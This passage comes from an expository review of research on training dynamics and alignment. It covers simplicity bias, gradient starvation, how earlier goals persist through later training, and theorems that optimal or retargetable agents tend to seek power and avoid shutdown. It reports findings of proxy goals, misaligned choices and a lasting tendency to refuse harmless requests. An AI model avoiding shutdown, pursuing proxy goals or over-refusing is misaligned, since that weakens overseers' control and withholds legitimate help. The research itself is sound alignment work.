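Practitioners have long stopped training early to keep models from fitting noise. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare early stopping with ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. They split the inputs into independent directions, each with its own variance s. By time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of each direction, while ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t fits a fraction s/(s + 1/t).

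In the two-feature model with α = 1%, the direction in which the features agree has a variance of 9.98, and the direction in which they differ has a variance of 0.018. At t = 10, gradient flow has fitted almost all of the first and 16% of the second. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 fits 99% of the first and 15% of the second. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

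They also show that the weights at every point in training exactly minimise the squared error plus a penalty that falls most heavily on low-variance directions and fades as training continues. An early-stopped linear model is therefore optimal, but for an objective that also favours small weights. The proxy does well under that objective because it needs only a small weight to have a large effect.

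The penalty protects against noise for the same reason that it hides the intended feature. Label noise adds an error to each fully fitted direction in proportion to 1/s, so the error is about 556 times larger in the direction where the features differ. Stopping early keeps most of that noise out of the weights, but it also keeps out most of the evidence about which feature the designers meant.

### The order of learning in neural networks

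Neural networks can represent far more than a weighted sum, but their early progress often looks much like that of a linear model. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's information about the correct label is redundant once a linear classifier's output is known. They trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In one task, networks learned to tell the first five classes of a standard image collection from the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, that classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information. An equally accurate random classifier would have accounted for 31%. The network kept this shared information even when training continued until it fitted every training example.

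*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, describes a similar progression in language models, whose predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. The paper cautions that the bias may be towards patterns that are frequent in the data and also happen to be simple, rather than towards simplicity itself. Both explanations fit the example of the cheese in the corner, because the corner is both a simple target and the usual one.

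*Gradient starvation* is one reason an early solution can hold back a later one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, under which an example's influence is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. In a two-way choice, an untrained network gives the wrong answer 50%. Once the proxy alone lowers that probability to 1%, ordinary examples have a fiftieth of their original influence, so the network learns little from them about any other feature.

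Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the training optimum. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, in a network wide enough to treat as linear in its weights. In their simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units separated two groups of points by a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight penalties and a different optimizer did not change this, but penalizing the network's outputs instead of its weights restored the curved boundary.

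Starvation thus affects networks that have reached the optimum as well as those that stopped early. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an extreme case of it in data where every feature predicts the label perfectly, which corresponds to α = 0. Their networks relied only on the simplest feature. Performance fell to chance when that feature was scrambled and did not change when all the others were.

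The linear model is also a favourable case because nonlinearity can bias which features a network relies on. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied how reliably each of two features predicted the label and how strongly each appeared in the input. Trained linear models relied on the features roughly as much as a statistically optimal classifier would. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias towards the stronger feature, and deeper networks had a larger bias. When the less reliable feature was amplified enough, networks relied more on it than on the more reliable one.

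LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a nonlinear counterpart of the two-feature example. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, which no linear rule can compute. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction r of cases. Suppose r shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and a two-layer network is trained for about as long as it would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut. The network then gets almost every case right when the shortcut matches the label and almost every case wrong when it doesn't.

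In the proof, the shortcut gets a large head start and grows exponentially. The network then becomes so confident on ordinary cases that they contribute very little gradient, and the growth of the correct rule nearly stops. The theorem says nothing about much longer training or a fixed r. For a fixed r, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse an idealized network with one neuron and estimate when the correct rule overtakes the shortcut:

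τ = log(√γ/w₀) / (2r(1 − r)γ), with γ = log((1 − r)/r)

Here τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, and w₀ is the small initial weight on the correct rule. With w₀ = 0.01, the crossing comes at τ ≈ 59 for r = 1% and at about 404 for r = 0.1%. In simulations with larger values of r, full networks eventually learned the correct rule, but some of their neurons continued to respond to the shortcut.

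### Complexity and regret in singular learning theory

None of these results concern an agent that learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* using singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

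The analysis replaces gradient descent with an idealized learner that does Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights w. After n episodes, it multiplies the prior by exp(−nGₙ(w)) and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gₙ(w) estimates the regret of the policy with weights w. The episodes may come from earlier policies, so the estimate reweights each episode by how likely that policy would have been to produce it. The result is called the *generalized posterior* because ordinary Bayesian inference uses the probability of the data, which rewards do not supply.

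The learner's preference for simplicity comes from counting weight settings. Around a policy at a local minimum of regret, the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. Halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 1,000 when λ = 10 and about a million when λ = 20. A policy with a small λ is simple in the sense that it doesn't need precisely tuned weights.

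Elliott and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of the region around such a minimum is proportional to exp(−F), where the free energy F is

F ≈ nG + λ log n

The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so regret decides the outcome in the long run. Before that, a simple policy with higher regret can win. If one policy has a regret higher by δG and a coefficient lower by δλ, the posterior switches from the simple policy to the better one at the sample size n* that satisfies

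n*/log n* = δλ/δG

With δλ = 10, n* is about 9,100 episodes if δG = 0.01 and about 117,000 if δG = 0.001. The switch is sudden. In the first case, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of the simple policy at 9,000 episodes and about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000.

A proxy policy that loses one unit of return in each distinguishing situation, and nothing elsewhere, has δG = α, so these two cases correspond to α = 1% and α = 0.1%. Making the distinguishing situations ten times rarer multiplies the required experience by about 13. The same change multiplied the correction time by 10 in the two-feature model and by about 7 in the one-neuron model.

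Unlike Theorem 1, the formula gives a reason to expect the proxy policies that researchers worry about rather than arbitrary bad ones. To stand still whenever the cheese is away from the corner, the mouse's network must represent an exception, which probably gives that policy a larger coefficient than always running to the corner. If so, the posterior favours running to the corner.

### Stages in a grid world

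Elliott and colleagues tested the theory's qualitative predictions in a version of the cheese-in-the-corner environment where the mouse moves on an 11 × 11 grid without internal walls. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of episodes and in a uniformly random square in the rest. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could compute the regret of every checkpoint exactly. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method.

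They used four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 and three discount factors from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 random seeds (independent runs) for each of the twelve combinations. Regret usually fell in steps, with long periods of almost constant behaviour in between. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, they also estimated the local learning coefficient in 25 runs:

| Phase | Behaviour | Estimated coefficient, mean | Standard deviation |
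|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal chance, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The classification also includes a phase 2a, in which the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese on the way. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the policies skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

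In one typical run, the mouse was still heading for the corner region after 2,000 updates. Stopping there would have produced a policy that often missed the cheese, although more training on the same levels corrected it. In phase 1 the mouse was inefficient even at pursuing the corner, wasting about half of its moves once it was against a wall. Its policy was neither training-optimal nor goal-optimal for the proxy.

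The rise in the coefficient is the more distinctive finding, since many theories predict that learning happens in stages. To estimate the coefficient, the researchers start from a checkpoint, add noise to the weights while pulling them back towards their checkpoint values, and measure the average increase in regret. They multiply this increase by 1,000, so an estimate of 28.4 means that the noise raised regret by about 0.028, and an estimate of 328.7 means about 0.33.

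A policy that is already bad has less room to get worse, which could produce low estimates in the early phases without any difference in complexity. Elliott and colleagues tested and rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were a linear function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001, from 23 runs), but a curved relationship could still explain them. They also re-estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret, which makes any difference between their estimates harder to attribute to regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction when a run passed between these phases, although these estimates varied much more between runs. If the result holds up, the geometry around a network's weights can reveal a difference between two policies that are equally good in every ordinary situation.

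### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Real training does not draw policies from a posterior. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how the posterior relates to the networks SGD produces, and they use the theory only to generate predictions to test.

The difference matters because the posterior depends on all weight settings at once and can jump from one region to another, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps. In the two-feature model with α above zero, the error has a single minimum, so the free energy formula, which compares minima, predicts no switch. Gradient flow still slows down near the proxy because the error falls so slowly in the direction that leads away from it. Pauses can also occur at saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but some direction still leads downhill. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath,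 2026) describes how gradient descent on linear networks passes from one saddle point to the next and learns one feature at each. Because gradient descent can produce a staircase of falling regret in these ways, such a staircase is weak evidence for the Bayesian account.

The grid-world timings give it only partial support. A formula fitted to the runs predicts the number of updates before the mouse moves from phase 1 to phase 2b:

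−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

A smaller γ penalizes delay more, which widens the regret gap between the two phases, and the switch did come sooner. A larger α should also widen the gap, because phase 1 often misses cheese that is away from the corner. But the fitted delay before the switch grows by about 69 updates for each 0.1 increase in α, which regret and complexity alone do not explain.

The sample size n* also doesn't predict how many episodes a real run needs. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it raises δG tenfold and reduces n* in the second example from 117,000 to 9,100. The theorem also requires that no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments meet this requirement if the network can represent an optimal policy, but most games of chance do not.

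Even so, the theory casts doubt on a common assumption in alignment, that training gets close enough to an optimal policy that is safe. According to Elliott and colleagues, any existing safety guarantees rely on this assumption. If "close enough" allows a regret of δG, the posterior can favor a policy outside that margin whenever that policy is simpler by more than δG·n/log n. More training raises this threshold, but only in proportion to n/log n. The experiments do not show how often this happens when distinguishing situations are rare, because the cheese was placed at random in at least 40% of their episodes.

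### When the early solution is the intended one

A preference for simple solutions helps when the intended goal is the simple one and training rewards something more complicated. The two-feature model covers this case if the features swap roles, so that the labels wrongly follow a while the designers want the program to follow b. With inputs a and 3b, the equations are the same as before. The output soon depends about 90% on b, and further training shifts that dependence to a with a time constant of 56 when α = 1%. Stopping at t = 1 preserves the dependence on b, most of which is lost by t = 100, so relaxing training-optimality makes the outcome less worrying here. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues addresses the same kind of error in the reward, but it relies on a bound on that error rather than on which feature is stronger.

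Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found both cases in one set of experiments by varying the number of training examples instead of the training time. They treat learning as compression and count the bits needed to describe a solution plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. The first number is fixed, and the second grows with the data. If a better predictor takes 8,000 more bits to describe than a simpler one but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the better compression after 80,000 examples.

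Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was small or large. When the digit's colour was a simple but less reliable clue, networks used the colour at first and switched to the shape once they had enough data. In another version, each image carried a small watermark. A network could predict the training labels better by memorizing many watermark patterns than by using the digit alone, but this would not work in a new setting. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data and used the watermarks instead when they had more. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions used an estimate of each feature's description length, based on how quickly a network learns that feature in isolation. The result therefore shows that learning speed predicts which feature a network will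 use, and does not test a separate notion of simplicity.

The choice of optimizer can also change the order in which a network learns features. Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD with Muon, a newer method that some developers now use for large language models because it trains faster. Networks trained with SGD learn features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while those trained with Muon learn them all at about the same rate. The researchers trained networks with each method on images of digits with an extra pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, the SGD networks relied on the digit for longer and did better on images without the pixel. When it was bright, the SGD networks learned the pixel first and the Muon networks did better. A designer therefore cannot tell which feature a network uses just from knowing that training stopped early.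 That also depends on how strongly each feature appears in the data and how the optimizer responds to differences in strength.

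## How goals from earlier training persist

Developers usually train a system in several stages with different objectives, but many formal models describe the learner only by its final objective. Earlier stages can still influence a system that reaches the optimum of the last one, because many policies can be optimal for the last objective and earlier training affects which of them the system ends up with.

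*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, researchers can ignore the intermediate steps and treat training as a prior updated by evidence, much as singular learning theory does. If it is high, they have to follow training step by step. The post does not settle which case is closer to the truth.

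### Maze agents with two successive goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents in small mazes to study how goals from earlier training persist. Each training maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 on every other step. Some agents trained on a single goal for 3 million steps, while others did the same and then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. In some runs, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

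When the goal is the only object in the maze, an agent that seeks anything red, anything cross-shaped or any object at all can do equally well. To find out what the agents had learned, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects, with one test environment for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been part of a goal. They ran each agent for 100 episodes in each environment and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

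They then summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means the agent favours the higher-scoring object by odds of 10 to 1. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents were therefore roughly Boltzmann-rational in their choices between objects, although nothing in training required consistent preferences.

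Some features were more salient, meaning they had more influence on what the agents pursued. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. On average, the two-stage agents showed the same pattern, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

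A feature shared by the old and new goals also inhibited new preferences. Compared with an agent trained only on a red cross, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses. The learning curves suggest that this is because an agent that already pursues a feature of the new goal has little left to learn, as in gradient starvation. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some runs the shared feature kept it from dropping. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order for goals with no shared feature.

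### Training as repeated projection

To explain these results, Brown and Young replace the network's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, one for each colour and shape, and simulate policy gradient training on those variables. They call the method latent policy gradients.

Let w be the list of latent variables and φ a list that has a 1 for each feature of an object and a 0 for every other feature. The value of the object is

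v = φ · Sw

where the saliency matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on it as the goal raises

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the outcome. The number τ sets how much randomness remains, so a larger τ describes a less reliable agent.

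The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of J with respect to p is 1 + τ log((1 − p)/p), which equals 1 − τv because v is the log-odds of reaching the goal. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p), and the gradient of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ, where Sᵀ is the transpose of S. Multiplying the three gives

∇J = (1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

Training therefore moves w along a single direction, Sᵀφ, and stops when v = 1/τ. The settings of w that satisfy φ · Sw = 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The direction Sᵀφ is perpendicular to this surface, so training takes w to the nearest point on it:

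w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Each training stage is a projection onto a hyperplane, and each later stage starts from the result of the previous one. A stage sets the value of one combination of the ten latent variables and leaves the nine perpendicular directions unchanged. Every point on the hyperplane is optimal for the current stage, so the gradient there is zero and more training on the same goal changes nothing.

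A small example uses only the features red, cross and diamond, with S equal to the identity matrix (no feature is more salient than another or affects another), τ = 1 and all weights starting at zero. A red cross is φ = (1, 1, 0). Its value has to rise from 0 to 1, and ‖φ‖² = 2, so the first stage of training adds half of φ and gives w = (0.5, 0.5, 0). A red diamond, (1, 0, 1), then already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The second stage supplies the missing 0.5 by adding a quarter of (1, 0, 1), which gives w = (0.75, 0.5, 0.25).

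The next table compares this with other training histories. Blue never appears in training, so a blue object's value comes only from its shape.

| Training | Weights (red, cross, diamond) | Red diamond | Blue cross | Blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
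| Both goals mixed | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first two agents value the red diamond equally, and both reached the optimum of a final training stage with that goal. But the agent trained only on the red diamond prefers a blue diamond to a blue cross, while the two-stage agent prefers the blue cross. The two-stage agent also values its old goal, the red cross, at 1.25, which is more than it values its current goal. Its weights show all three effects from the mazes. The weight on cross stays at 0.5, the weight on red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the weight on diamond is half what it would have been without the first stage.

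In this example, stopping the last stage early makes the older preference stronger. Halfway through the second projection, the weights are (0.625, 0.5, 0.125), and the blue cross leads the blue diamond by 0.375, compared with 0.25 when the projection is complete. The first goal therefore persists even under training-optimality, and relaxing that assumption makes it persist more strongly.

Different training data can remove the earlier goal. If every maze in the second stage also contains a red cross as a distractor, time spent on the cross reduces reward, which makes these mazes distinguishing situations for the earlier goal. Solving Brown and Young's equations for this case gives weights of about (0.87, −0.29, 1.16), and the agent clearly prefers the blue diamond.

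### How well the model predicts the agents

Brown and Young fitted S, τ and a common starting value for the latent variables (57 numbers) to the choices of all the agents together. They compared this model with a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. The next table gives each version's average error, which is the KL divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither).

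| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting values separately to each agent's observed choices, with one value per feature, gives an error of 0.125. The full model achieves 89% of this fit's improvement over equal probabilities, compared with 88% for the version without order and 67% for the version with only the last stage. Earlier stages clearly matter, but knowing which goals they contained captures most of their contribution. The small example has the same pattern. The weights from sequential training are three times as far from those of the agent trained on the last goal alone as from those of the agent trained on both goals mixed.

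The effect of order is therefore real but small in these data, and Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet capture it fully. They trained each agent with a single random seed, so a surprising preference could be due to chance in that run, although averages over many combinations of goals are more reliable. All the agents used the same convolutional network architecture and the same algorithm, proximal policy optimization, in one kind of maze. The strong influence of shape probably reflects that architecture. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

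Brown and Young say that much longer training might weaken the influence of old preferences. In their projection model, extra training doesn't weaken this influence once the last stage has converged, so longer second stages would be a useful test of the model.

### Earlier dispositions in language models

Language models usually go through pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate example responses, and then preference optimization or other reinforcement learning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the effects of pre-training persist through the later stages. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems, then asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios. After identical SFT and preference optimization, a model pre-trained on many synthetic documents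 about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model pre-trained on ordinary text.

In one contrary result, a model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was worse than the ordinary model before the later stages of training but better after them. Early training still had a lasting effect, but not the one the documents' content would suggest. Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not test the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that is now common. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

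Earlier training can also leave a difference that tests don't detect until training continues. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pre-trained model with a billion parameters and continued its pre-training on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text, about 1% as many as it had already been trained on. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two versions scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Lu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train both to compute greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 points in the safety-text version.

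The reward in that last stage had nothing to do with refusals. If training were a projection with no interaction between features, refusals would not have changed. Networks evidently move in directions that the reward does not specify, and earlier training affects how far they move.

Order mattered much more here than in the mazes. Lu and colleagues gave two versions the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, followed by the same SFT and preference optimization. On one set of harmful requests, refusals fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 when it came first. *Commutator Memory* (2026) finds that two updates leave a component in the weights that changes sign when their order is swapped, as the difference between the two sequential agents in the example does. The benefit of the safety text shrank to almost nothing when it made up only about 0.01% of pre-training.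 The behavior that survived was also a general tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones.

Other experiments tested how easily later training can change a disposition. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT changed these positions quickly. Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed them much less, although supportive answers on climate change rose by as much as 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly expressed similar values, so training on them put little pressure on the models' positions.

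Bhatia and colleagues then built preference data in which the two answers in each pair took opposite sides. Direct preference optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, strongly reinforced a position the model already tended to take. When the data favoured the opposite position, the method moved the model only part of the way towards it. Proximal policy optimization changed almost nothing, because its objective included a penalty for departing from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes, so some of the persistence came from the final training objective itself.

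Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from much larger models. The pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were given only SFT. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of safety, alignment and cheating at a programming task. The paper does not extend the finding to other model families. Similar average scores also do not show that the later training stages left every disposition unchanged, as the matched models of Lu and colleagues illustrate.

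Some dispositions do not survive later training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training is much harder to erase. Persistence can also differ between two preferences in the same experiment. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models learned a preference about cheese and a pro-American preference, then went through reinforcement learning that opposed neither. The cheese preference remained at 90.0% or more, but the pro-American one ended between 18.8% and 89.0%.

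The effects of reinforcement learning can also persist through later training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compares a model trained to show beneficial traits with the same model before that training. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the original model's scores on three broad alignment tests by 0.27 to 0.46, and the trained model's by 0.07 to 0.16. The comparison doesn't show whether the beneficial traits caused the smaller drops, since a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

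### Models that use only the final objective

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a compatible goal at random, which leaves out the agent's history. Neither a blue cross nor a blue diamond appears in a final stage on the red diamond, so their assumption gives no reason to expect the agent to prefer one over the other, although the agent's history does.

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers every policy that is near-optimal for minimax regret, so it holds whatever goal a network learned earlier in training. An earlier goal can still make such a policy harder to reach.

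Persistence can make a conclusion more or less worrying, depending on which stage had the better goal. If a developer trains on a proxy first and a correct reward afterwards, the proxy goal may persist even if the last stage reaches its optimum. In the same way, good dispositions from earlier training may partly survive a flawed reward in the last stage.

In the mazes, a modeller could correct most of the error by including the goals from every training stage, without representing the order of the stages. The refusal experiments suggest that this would not be enough for language models, because training on the same texts in a different order led to quite different losses.

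## Shutdown avoidance with and without optimal policies

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that trained agents usually avoid shutdown builds on two earlier results about power-seeking. The first assumes that agents act optimally, and the second drops that assumption. Krakovna and Kramar restore the assumption to apply the argument to trained agents. All three papers concern the idea that many goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, because an agent can do very little once it is off.

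### A symmetry argument about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examined whether this idea holds without assuming that machines have human-like instincts. They define a state's power as the average return an optimal agent could get from then on, over a range of reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, while one that lets it settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

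The main argument is about which actions are optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. There are three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player at once, the player ends up with a cherry, or the player ends up with an apple. A reward function assigns the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Rearranging the rewards gives six possible reward functions, and this set is called the reward function's orbit.

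| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Swapping the rewards for death and the cherry turns any reward function that favours death into one that favours survival. At least half of the reward functions in the orbit therefore favour survival, and here four of the six do.

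When Turner and colleagues say that "most reward functions" favour an action, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour it as favour the alternative. This definition doesn't require a probability distribution over reward functions, but it counts every rearrangement equally. They acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. For example, a designer who wants Pac-Man to survive will not choose a row of the table at random.

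For shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider a very patient agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could stay forever in at least one other state, then at least as many members of each orbit favour avoiding shutdown as favour ending there. The proof requires an optimal policy and a finite, fully observable environment, although Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely.

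An example in the paper's appendix shows that an agent's limitations can change which action seeks power. The agent chooses between two regions. The left region has two final states, both easy to find. The right region has three, but two of them each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). With random rewards between 0 and 1, the left region has a power of 2/3. The right region has a power of 3/4 for an optimal agent but only 1/2 for an agent that will never find the two hard-to-find states, so the limited agent gains power by going left instead.

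### Decision rules that need not be optimal

Turner and Tadepalli found that the counting argument depends on retargetability, not optimality. An agent is retargetable if changing its parameters θ can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The parameters could be a reward function or any other setting that can be rearranged. The agent's decision rule is n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, for every θ that makes the agent more likely to bring about an outcome in A than one in B, there are n rearrangements of θ that make B more likely. The rearranged settings must be permissible, and no two settings that favour A may lead to the same rearranged setting.

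They prove that, for such a rule, at least n times as many members of every orbit favour B as favour A. Each setting that favours A is matched with n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match. In the Pac-Man table, the rule "pick the outcome with the highest reward" is 2-retargetable from death to survival.

Many suboptimal rules also favour survival. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the rewards in the table is more likely to survive than to die in all six cases if β is below about 0.096, and in four of the six if β is higher. A rule that picks an outcome at random favours survival too. The probability of death, averaged over the six cases, is exactly 1/3 for any rule that distinguishes between outcomes only by their rewards, even one that seeks the lowest reward. Relaxing optimality in this way does not weaken the conclusion, but the tendency to survive is weak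 evidence about an agent's goals, because the random rule ignores goals and still shows it.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem lets an agent choose badly between outcomes, but the agent must be able to bring about the outcomes it chooses. The random rule they consider picks a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that reaches it. The theorem would not apply to a player that presses buttons at random and soon runs into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first case to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem also does not apply to a rule that always picks death, because that rule is not retargetable.

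### Exploration in Montezuma's Revenge

A partly trained network may lack that ability. Turner and Tadepalli discuss this problem using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Early reinforcement learning methods did badly at the game because its rewards are rare.

In this example, the reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, since the player can then be in more places with more combinations of items. If N_leave screens require leaving and N_stay do not, an optimal policy is n-retargetable towards leaving, where n is N_leave/N_stay rounded down. An optimal policy therefore leaves the room under most rearrangements of the reward.

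A learning algorithm may behave differently from an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli consider a simpler reward, which gives each item in the player's inventory a fixed value. DQN, an algorithm from 2015 that learns to estimate the value of each action, did not explore well enough to leave the first room. No assignment of values to the items would have made it leave, so it was not retargetable. An algorithm that could explore the next three rooms would be retargetable. If it stayed in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli think that Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers promising places and returns to them, is even more retargetable.

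They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method is more useful when developers can direct it to many tasks. On this view, limited capability suppresses the tendency to seek power, which grows as training improves. This is a prediction about technology and isn't part of the theorem.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a decision rule approaches a retargetable one as training continues, it will show the same tendency after some finite amount of training. That amount depends on where training starts. Suppose an agent with the two-action softmax policy from earlier chooses between shutdown and one alternative, and one action earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the agent begins by choosing shutdown 95% of the time, it still favours shutdown at t = 10 whichever action is rewarded. Swapping the rewards starts to change which action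 it favours only at t ≈ 13. If it instead begins by choosing the alternative 95% of the time, it favours the alternative under both reward assignments until t ≈ 13. Stopping early can therefore weaken or strengthen shutdown avoidance, depending on the network's initial policy. In environments like those that Li, Wei and colleagues constructed, the required training time could be enormous.

### The shutdown theorem for trained agents

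Designers do not choose rewards at random, so a count over all reward functions is weak evidence about a system they have trained. Krakovna and Kramar therefore count only the goals in the training-compatible set, which are those under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

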